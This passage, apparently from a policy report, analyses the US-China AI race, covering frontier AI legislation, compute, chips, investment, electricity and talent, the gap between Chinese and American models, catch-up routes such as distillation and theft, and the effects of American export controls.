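American politics has since moved away from the pattern Abiri described. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. For months before that, the Trump administration had dismissed the security risks of AI and tried to override state safety laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier AI by October.

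In December, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI before it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
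- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

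None of the three would override stronger state laws, a large change from the ten-year ban of 2025 and from an earlier 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that this draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years.

Fear of China does not always defeat regulation, since some members of Congress are seriously proposing to license frontier models or cap their progress. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House also gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Politicians still feared China, but events at home had alarmed them too. Some supporters of regulation also adopted the language of the race. When Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, he said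 it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

Abiri could still be right about what Congress will pass. None of the three proposals is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

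### How a mistaken belief could start a race

Suppose American leaders believe that China is racing to superintelligence when it is not. They cut off China's chip supply, free their own companies from regulation and announce that they want global dominance. Seeing these moves and unsure what the Americans intend, Chinese leaders may decide that falling behind would be dangerous and put more money into chips and frontier models. American analysts then take the spending as proof that China was racing all along.

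Arbel and Tokson call this kind of belief a "hyperstition", because people make it true by acting on it. The result is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe.

Chips offer the best evidence that something like this can happen. Chan says American restrictions, first under Trump and then under Biden, shocked China's leaders into making self-sufficiency in chips a priority. The current Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls. But China had set out in 2014 to become a leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030, so American pressure strengthened an existing ambition. There is no sign yet of a comparable turn towards superintelligence.

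American rhetoric may also weaken people in China who argue for caution. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it shows how a slogan meant for American voters could affect a debate in Beijing. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that the effects could spread beyond AI, because a cornered China would look for other ways to put pressure on the United States, possibly around Taiwan.

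American fears may still be right, and if China were racing, many of the same measures would be sensible. The United States could lose its lead if it wrongly assumes that China is not racing, but the opposite mistake could create the competitor it fears. A state-led Chinese drive would probably involve visible steps, such as gathering chips from several companies into one project. American officials could look for those steps before acting as though China had taken them, although a lead of several months would give them little time.

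## What each country is strong in

The United States has far more private money and advanced chips, while China generates more electricity and manufactures more goods. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which collects the research group's estimates up to November 2026, and Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The electricity and manufacturing figures come from *Balancing a Bigger China* by Rush Doshi, who runs the China Strategy Initiative at the Council on Foreign Relations.

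AI chips vary greatly in computing power, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that could do the same amount of computing.

| Input | United States | China | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Expected 2026 output of the leading chip designer, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
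| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Stanford HAI, 2026 |
| Electricity production | About half of China's | About twice America's | Doshi, 2026 |
| Manufacturing capacity | About half of China's | About twice America's | Doshi, 2026 |
| Share of AI patents granted worldwide, 2024 | 12% | 74% | Stanford HAI, 2026 |

### Compute

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That estimate counts chips by owner, wherever they are, while the newer 72% figure is based on customs records and counts them by the country where they ended up. Neither method counts computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad as China's. An older study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the American share at 75% and the Chinese share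 at 15%, but it covered only known supercomputers, so China's share has not necessarily fallen.

China's share is harder to estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds because little information about them is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute and three-quarters of what Huawei is likely to produce in 2026. Even so, Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap with the big American companies, because that would take millions of chips.

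Counting data centres overstates the American lead. The United States has 5,427 and China has 449, but the same list shows 529 in Germany, and Stanford HAI warns that the count does not account for the size of the buildings or what is in them. Comparing the largest sites is more useful. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

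A country's total compute is a poor guide to what one determined project could do. Epoch AI points out that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier laboratories. At the end of 2025 xAI, a leading American laboratory, had only about 3% of the world's compute. China had around 10% and could in principle give a single national project more than xAI had, but it would have to take the chips from the companies now using them. A sevenfold disadvantage in total compute would therefore hurt China more in spreading AI through the economy than in a concentrated attempt at superintelligence.

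### Chips

The two main parts of an AI chip are logic, which does the calculations, and memory, which stores data and feeds it to the logic. Huawei has trouble getting enough of either.

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about 113 million transistors into each square millimetre of logic on its best process in mass production. Taiwan's TSMC fits about twice as many on the process Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. American export controls stop SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own versions until after 2030.

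Memory is the tighter limit for now. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and delivers data very quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but only about 240,000 of them will have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the computing power it produces could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but Nvidia's chips are also getting more computing power from each gigabyte of memory.

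Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more chips. One of its systems links 384 of them, against 72 in Nvidia's equivalent. Huawei's newest chip is rated at about a seventh as many calculations per second as Nvidia's B300, but if it costs half as much, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's advantage per dollar is only about three and a half to one. In practice, Nvidia's advantage is larger because its software makes fuller use of the hardware.

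The United States depends on companies in Taiwan and South Korea for this lead. Nvidia designs its chips, but Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, along with almost every other leading AI chip. Two of the three main producers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. A war over Taiwan would therefore badly damage the American AI industry, although TSMC began expanding production in the United States in 2025. China would probably suffer more. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China was 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

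### Money

Private investors put 23 times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones in 2025. The gap is growing, since American investment rose by 160% that year and Chinese investment by 32%.

These figures understate Chinese spending because they leave out government money. Much of that money comes through government guidance funds, which try to make a profit while also advancing official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Because that total covers more than two decades, it is better compared with the $131.8 billion that private investors put into Chinese AI from 2013 to 2025 than with a single year of American investment. Adding the two sums reduces the American lead over those years from almost six to one to about two and a half to one. This ratio is rough because the periods differ, some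 deals may appear in both totals, and the American figure also leaves out government money. In March 2025, China also announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

The private investment figures also exclude most of what large companies spend on their own data centres. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the world's capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year, several times the total private investment Stanford HAI recorded for 2025. Since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, much of that spending must be American.

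American labs also earn far more from customers, which helps them pay for the next generation of models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Electricity, researchers and factories

China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, told Ostrovsky that energy is the input in which America is least competitive. China has also been expanding its grid rapidly, so it has recent experience building power stations and transmission lines, which American companies now need.

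Nobody has a good count of AI researchers in both countries. Stanford HAI finds 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, more than four times as many as in second-place India, but its data do not cover people in China. Ostrovsky cites an analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which found that China produces far more top researchers than the United States. Many go to work in America, but the share working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022.

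Ostrovsky also cites a Stanford study which found that more than half of the team behind DeepSeek's R1 model had never left China to study or work. Visa restrictions would not have stopped those people from learning their trade, but they could hurt the United States, which has long relied on foreign talent. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and most of the fall is recent. America still attracts more of them than it loses, but a $100,000 charge on visas for skilled workers will not help it attract more.

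Chinese researchers publish more AI papers than Americans and receive more citations. They wrote 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Patents are harder to interpret. China receives about six times as many AI patents as the United States, but American patents receive 52% of all citations to AI patents, compared with 30% for Chinese patents. Citations are also an imperfect measure of importance, because inventors tend to cite patents from their own country.

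China has more manufacturing capacity than the next nine countries combined. Doshi says it makes three-quarters of the world's batteries and 80% of consumer drones, and refines 90% of critical minerals. China also installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, nearly nine times the American number, according to Wilkins in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*. Factories do little to help a laboratory train a better language model, but they matter a great deal if AI turns out to be used mainly in moving machines such as robots and drones.

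### How each input limits the others

How much useful computing a country can do depends on whichever runs out first, electricity or good chips. A data centre without enough electricity has to leave chips idle, and one with plenty of electricity but poor chips does less computing per watt.

A rough calculation shows how differently this affects the two countries. According to Stanford HAI, at the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equal to 17.1 million H100s and 29.6 gigawatts of data-centre power to run them. That is about 1.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. At this rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.5 gigawatts. Even if they used three times as much electricity for the same work, the total would be under 5 gigawatts, which is little for China's grid.

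At the same rate, Nvidia's 2026 chips would need about 40 gigawatts, more than New York state uses at its peak. The real figure will be lower, because newer chips do more with each watt and some will go to other countries. But American companies still have to find many times as much new power as Chinese chips need. Most of China's advantage in electricity is of little use to AI until China has more chips.

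Better chips can also make up for a shortage of electricity. Nvidia claims its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, so a company that upgrades could multiply its computing without a new power station. A country that cannot get the newer chips has to build several times as much generating capacity to keep up.

Money cannot always remove these limits. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. American companies can buy the chips but may have to wait for a connection to the grid. This is one reason the 23-to-one gap in private investment does not produce a proportional gap in model quality.

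Skilled researchers can make up for some missing compute by designing models that need less of it, as DeepSeek did. But they need compute to test their ideas, and research would need even more if AI did much of it, since a country's chips would limit how many AI systems it could run as researchers. The American advantage in chips would then matter more than China's supply of graduates, as people who expect an intelligence explosion generally assume.

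China can also use its strengths to bargain for what it lacks. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. Stanford FSI's *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale* reports Doshi's view that the restrictions effectively forced Washington to retreat from parts of its trade and export-control policies. If the US cannot quickly replace China's supply, China may be able to use it to bargain for chips it cannot make.

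### Gross and net power

Combining these inputs requires a measure of national strength. Analysts often use gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), argues that GDP is misleading because it counts a country's assets and ignores its liabilities. A government has to feed, police and care for its people before it can spend anything on competing abroad, so a country with a billion poor people may produce a great deal and have little to spare.

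Beckley would prefer to measure net resources, meaning what remains after these costs. Since nobody publishes such accounts for every country, he multiplies GDP by GDP per head as a simple stand-in. GDP represents the size of the economy, and GDP per head how efficiently the country uses its resources. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of a book in which he uses the same index, notes that he also treats GDP per head as a sign of military efficiency.

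The formula is equivalent to GDP squared divided by population. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so its score relative to America's is the square of the GDP ratio, divided by about four.

The result depends heavily on whether one converts yuan into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for prices. Because many things cost less in China, purchasing power parity makes the Chinese economy look larger. Doshi puts China's GDP at 25% to 30% above America's on this measure. At market rates it is smaller than America's. In a 2025 essay that Vandenbroeck reproduces, Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, and Doshi wrote that it had surpassed 70% of America's. It has fallen below that level since its peak, so the table also shows the result for 65%.

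| China as a percentage of the United States | GDP | GDP per head | Beckley's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rates, lower figure | 65% | 16% | 11% |
| Market rates, higher figure | 70% | 18% | 12% |
| Purchasing power, lower figure | 125% | 31% | 39% |
| Purchasing power, higher figure | 130% | 33% | 42% |

The United States is eight or nine times as strong as China at market exchange rates, but only about two and a half times as strong at purchasing power parity. The results differ so much because the formula squares GDP, so any disagreement about GDP is squared too. The United States is ahead either way, which supports Beckley's main point, but China is a much more serious rival at 40% of American strength than at 11%.

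Which exchange rate is better depends on the part of AI being measured. Market rates are better for what China has to import, such as foreign chips and chipmaking machines. Purchasing-power rates are better for what it can get at home, including engineers, construction and electricity. Neither rate measures China's most serious shortage, which is of the best chips, because export controls keep it from buying many of them at any price.

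The index also counts a larger population only as a disadvantage. If China's population fell by half while its GDP stayed the same, its score would double. That may make sense for a government paying for pensions and hospitals, but a larger population contains more people with the talent to become AI researchers. A national average is also a poor measure of what a laboratory staffed by the country's best graduates can do, or of how much a government could achieve by concentrating its resources on one goal.

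### The case for counting allies

Campbell and Doshi believe Americans now underestimate China. Their main argument is about industrial scale. Doshi says that among industrial countries with similar productivity, the larger ones tend to win over time. Britain industrialised first but lost its lead to Germany and the United States, which had bigger markets and more talent. Britain's share of world manufacturing fell by half between 1870 and 1910. Doshi thinks America's position today is closer to Britain's in 1900 than to its own in 1945.

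Doshi and Beckley disagree about the condition of similar productivity. China's GDP per head is at most a third of America's, so its people are much less productive on average, but its makers of batteries, electric cars and drones can compete with anyone. Beckley's average includes hundreds of millions of people who work in much poorer conditions, while Doshi looks mostly at the industries that would matter in a contest between great powers. Doshi's approach seems more useful for AI, although it also draws attention to advanced chips, where Chinese industry is well behind.

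Doshi accepts that China has an ageing population, stalled productivity and debts of about 300% of GDP, but argues that it can still become more formidable while its economy slows. After the housing market fell, for example, the state redirected loans towards industry, which wasted a lot of money but made Chinese manufacturers more competitive. Demographic decline may not have much effect for another ten or fifteen years, which is longer than many people expect the race to superintelligence to last.

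*The Arsenal of Democracy* (Freymann and Halem, 2025) says America's ability to deter China is shrinking quickly. It attributes this to the failure of American and allied industry to produce and maintain enough advanced weapons, not to a lack of invention. Stanford FSI reports that China has roughly 500 times America's shipbuilding capacity. Better AI might help design ships, but America would still need the industrial capacity to build them.

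As a remedy, Campbell and Doshi propose "allied scale", in which the United States and its partners pool their economic, technological and military strengths. Doshi's proposed coalition includes the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Canada, Mexico, Australia and New Zealand. Together with the United States, they have more than twice China's GDP at purchasing power parity and spend more than twice as much on defence. They account for about half of world manufacturing, compared with a third for China. Japanese and South Korean companies would help rebuild American shipyards, and TSMC would put more of its factories in the United States. Members would coordinate their export controls and respond together if China used trade to punish one of them.

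These totals show what the coalition could do if it acted as one country, which it does not. India is not a US treaty ally, and many European companies depend on sales to China. Doshi acknowledges that Trump has raised tariffs on allies, threatened to seize a NATO member's territory and left many partners looking for ways to depend less on America. He thinks the damage can be repaired because alliances survived the Vietnam War and the invasion of Iraq, but he expects rebuilding trust to take time.

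American designs, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory already combine to produce advanced chips that China cannot match. This is the strongest evidence for Campbell and Doshi's proposal of allied scale, but it also means that America's most important advantage in AI depends on governments it does not control.

### Who is ahead overall

Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky in January 2026 that the United States was clearly leading "in most metrics", but added that the best metrics were numbers nobody had. The figures support him on the inputs to today's frontier models. American companies have more and better chips and more money to buy them, and China would still be far behind in compute even if smuggling were several times higher than estimated.

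JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that America is ahead in frontier models and advanced compute, while China has many AI engineers, cheap models and control over critical supplies. This is more accurate than Wilkins's conclusion that China is clearly taking the lead, which is based on its papers, patents and robots. Those figures show that China is a top scientific and industrial power. But a country can file most of the world's AI patents and still lack the chips to train the best model, and the robots in Chinese factories mainly show how much China manufactures.

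Which country someone considers stronger overall depends on what they expect AI to require. The United States has a large advantage if the priority is training the most capable model in the next few years, while China has one if the priority is building machines and powering them. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War looks weaker because China, unlike Iraq, has twice the manufacturing capacity of the United States.

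## How long a lead lasts and what export controls do to it

American companies have several times as much compute as Chinese ones, but their models are only months ahead. In most tests during 2026, the best Chinese models did about as well as American models released three to eight months earlier. Analysts disagree about whether American export controls have slowed China.

### Measuring the gap

The usual way to measure the lead is to take the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests and look up when an American model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo,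 was 177 days behind.

This kind of gap grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, so the "three months" partly reflects when Raschka calculated it.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) runs its own tests and uses all the results to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each question is. Epoch AI has separate indexes for general ability and cybersecurity. Stanford HAI's AI Index gives the gap as a percentage instead of a length of time.

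The table includes results from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Zhipu is now called Z.ai.

| Measured by | Model | Kind of task | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
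| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | Best Chinese model | People's preferences between answers | 2.7% |

### Why the measurements disagree

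Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months before it. CAISI, which included some tests with secret questions, put it eight months behind. On three public sets of school mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a secret test in which models rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

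*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Companies can train a model for a public test, sometimes by accident, because the questions and answers circulate online. The private results are probably a better guide to how a model will handle new work.

CAISI is part of a government that wants to win the race, and outsiders cannot check the test questions it keeps secret. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached similar conclusions about cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most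 of 2025.

Percentages are harder to interpret than months. Stanford HAI's figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. The top models are rated around 1,500, so a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, which means people would prefer the leading model's answer about 56% of the time. Many everyday questions are too easy to show differences between the best models.

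Other percentage estimates use different scales. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. A small percentage can hide a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means that if V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

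The size of the American lead also depends on the task. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects estimated it at three to five months. A week after the release, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

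The gap has probably narrowed since 2025, but it shouldn't be expected to close on a predicted date. In a June 2026 post, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin, who runs an AI company, found that the gap was shrinking on one popular index but had stayed at just under five months when averaged over 18 benchmarks. On 3 December, the date in Dborin's title, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

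### What unreleased models hide

All these comparisons start from a model's public release, although the company's staff may have been using it for months. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the few restricted models with published test results, scored 57% at building attacks on Chrome in CAISI's July tests, compared with 38% for Anthropic's public model Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. But the public model GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on the other cybersecurity test, so Anthropic's hidden advantage was partial and brief.

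Chinese companies can hold models back too. ByteDance does not publish the weights of its leading models, so comparisons of open-weight models leave them out. The gap between the two countries could therefore be smaller than the one Raschka measured.

Private models matter most in a race to superintelligence. A company with an AI that was very good at AI research might keep it for its own researchers instead of selling access. The company's real lead could then grow for months while the gap between public models stayed the same. The private model would also be harder to copy, because rivals learn a great deal from what companies release.

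### How rivals catch up

Chinese laboratories can follow American ones through published research, open weights, distillation, theft and hiring. Published research has been the most important over the long run. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. American companies now reveal much less about their methods, but rivals can still learn from a new product that something is possible and roughly where to look. They can then avoid repeating many of the developer's failed experiments.

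Open weights save even more work, because a company can start from someone else's finished model. At present this helps American companies as well as Chinese ones. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, writes that the American coding-tool company Cursor said it had trained its own advanced model but had actually adapted Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

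Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A company can distil a closed model without access to its weights by sending it many questions and collecting the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic wants stricter controls on China, so it had a reason to publicise this. Graylin says most or all laboratories distil each other's models, and American companies catch Chinese ones more easily because customers have to use closed models through the developer's own service. Chinese developers cannot see who is distilling an open model on a private computer.

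In distillation, a student model can learn only from the answers its teacher model gives. American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, for example, so a rival cannot easily collect good answers to them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than at other work. Distillation also depends on having a better model to copy, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. Ahmed warned in November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), that a crackdown on distillation, together with export controls, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

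Theft could give a rival all of a developer's work at once, including unreleased models. A model's weights are computer files, and a thief who copied them would need enough chips to run the model but would not have to repeat the training. China is not publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but people have stolen related secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese companies.

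People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its work on AI models. A researcher like Wu knows which promising ideas failed, information that companies rarely publish.

These channels help a rival stay close but don't necessarily let it catch up. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep getting better at more valuable work. To dominate permanently, a country would have to shut off the channels or improve too quickly for them to matter.

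### DeepSeek R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI hid most of this reasoning from users and did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way.

DeepSeek compared R1 with a version of o1, then the best reasoning model available to the public, that was about a month old. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1, but did slightly worse on difficult science questions. Raschka's broader index puts the lag at 130 days, counting from the o1 preview. When R1 came out, OpenAI had already announced results from its next model, o3, which was considerably stronger but was not released to the public until April.

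DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model, V3, which it trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first American export controls, and it was legal to sell to China until October 2023. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to work around this.

The famous figure of about $5.6 million was for V3, and came from multiplying 2.79 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in its V3 report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the price of the chips. At $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $60 million. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 took another $294,000 of computing. People who said DeepSeek had matched American companies at a tiny fraction of the cost were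 often comparing its final training runs with its rivals' entire budgets.

DeepSeek was still efficient. Epoch AI describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the price to users. Some of DeepSeek's knowledge may have come from American models. OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation. DeepSeek denied copying o1's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

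R1 shows that a well-run laboratory with a few thousand good chips could copy a new method within months, but not that compute no longer matters. The additional training was cheap because the method was new and nobody had yet applied much compute to it. In Interconnects, Lambert similarly describes R1 as a very quick change of direction and Kimi K3 as the result of scaling up familiar methods. K3 is therefore harder to reconcile with the expectation that a shortage of compute would hold China back.

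### What the United States has restricted

American export controls have changed almost every year. The Commerce Department limits the performance of chips that can be sold to China, Nvidia designs a chip that stays within the limits, and the department then decides whether to restrict that chip too.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted chips that both calculated and exchanged data above set speeds, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia made the A800 and H800, with slower connections |
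| October 2023 | Dropped the test of connection speed, which stopped sales of the A800 and H800 | Nvidia made the H20, with much less computing power but fast memory |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Huawei had to rely on stockpiles, smuggling and Chinese memory |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Nvidia stopped selling it to China |
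| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue | Beijing required its companies to seek permission |

The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20, since it can do more than six times as many calculations per second. But Graylin, writing in 2026, cites remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China. By then, some of the restrictions came from the Chinese government.

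Smugglers supply some of the missing chips. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced that he would allow licensed exports of the H200, American prosecutors revealed a case against a network that had illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries. The controls mainly cover where chips are shipped, so a developer in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet. Renting is less secure for China than owning chips, because a government can cut off a customer much more easily than it can recover an exported chip.

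### Whether the controls slow China down

Alvin Graylin and technology policy consultant Paul Triolo made a well-known case against export controls in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025). They argued that the controls push China to build its own supply chain and make it harder for the two countries to deal with shared dangers. In their view, neither country can win in any lasting sense, so both would do better to cooperate.

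Graylin adds in his 2026 essay that the American lead fell from 12–14 months to about two or three while the controls tightened. He expects good models to become so cheap and common that a country will gain more from using AI well than from having the best model. He would limit the controls to military technology and the most dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also called the controls a "failure" in a 2025 speech, although Nvidia loses sales because of them.

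Supporters of controls can point to shortages inside China, such as Huawei's lack of memory. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. Even Graylin accepts that the controls have limited Chinese chipmakers in the near term and puts their products one to two generations behind the best Western ones.

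The size of the gap doesn't show whether the controls worked. Without them, it might have closed completely, or it might have narrowed just as much because Chinese laboratories were improving anyway. The controls also take years to have their full effect. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on chips it could buy legally under the 2022 rules, so R1 provides very little evidence about whether the stricter 2023 rules worked.

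To show that export controls slow China, their supporters would need evidence that Chinese companies cancelled, shrank or delayed training because they lacked chips, and that this became more common as the rules tightened. The report about DeepSeek describes one such case. Graylin and Triolo would have to show that China is making more chips than it would have made without the controls, and that the extra chips make up for those it cannot buy. China's plans for its chip industry date from 2014, so the controls cannot explain all of the industry's growth.

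A rough calculation suggests that the controls work in the short run. Huawei's expected output in 2026 has about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. If Chinese companies could buy a tenth of Nvidia's output, they would get more than two and a half times the computing power Huawei will make. So even if Huawei would make no chips without the controls, the controls would leave China with less computing power this year than it would otherwise have.

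That conclusion assumes that Beijing would let its companies buy the chips, which it has been reluctant to do. Its reluctance is also a problem for Graylin's argument, because if China keeps pursuing self-reliance even when Washington offers it the H200, relaxing the controls may do little to change its course. American restrictions probably helped convince Chinese leaders that they could not rely on foreign chips, and one offer that a later president could withdraw would not change their minds.

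The case for export controls depends on how quickly AI develops, more than either side usually admits. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, delaying China's access to compute could matter more than the risk of strengthening Huawei in the 2030s. If AI develops gradually over decades, the United States may lose a large market and most of its influence over Chinese chip supplies for a temporary advantage. People who want to win a race to superintelligence and people who want to preserve a general lead could therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the controls.

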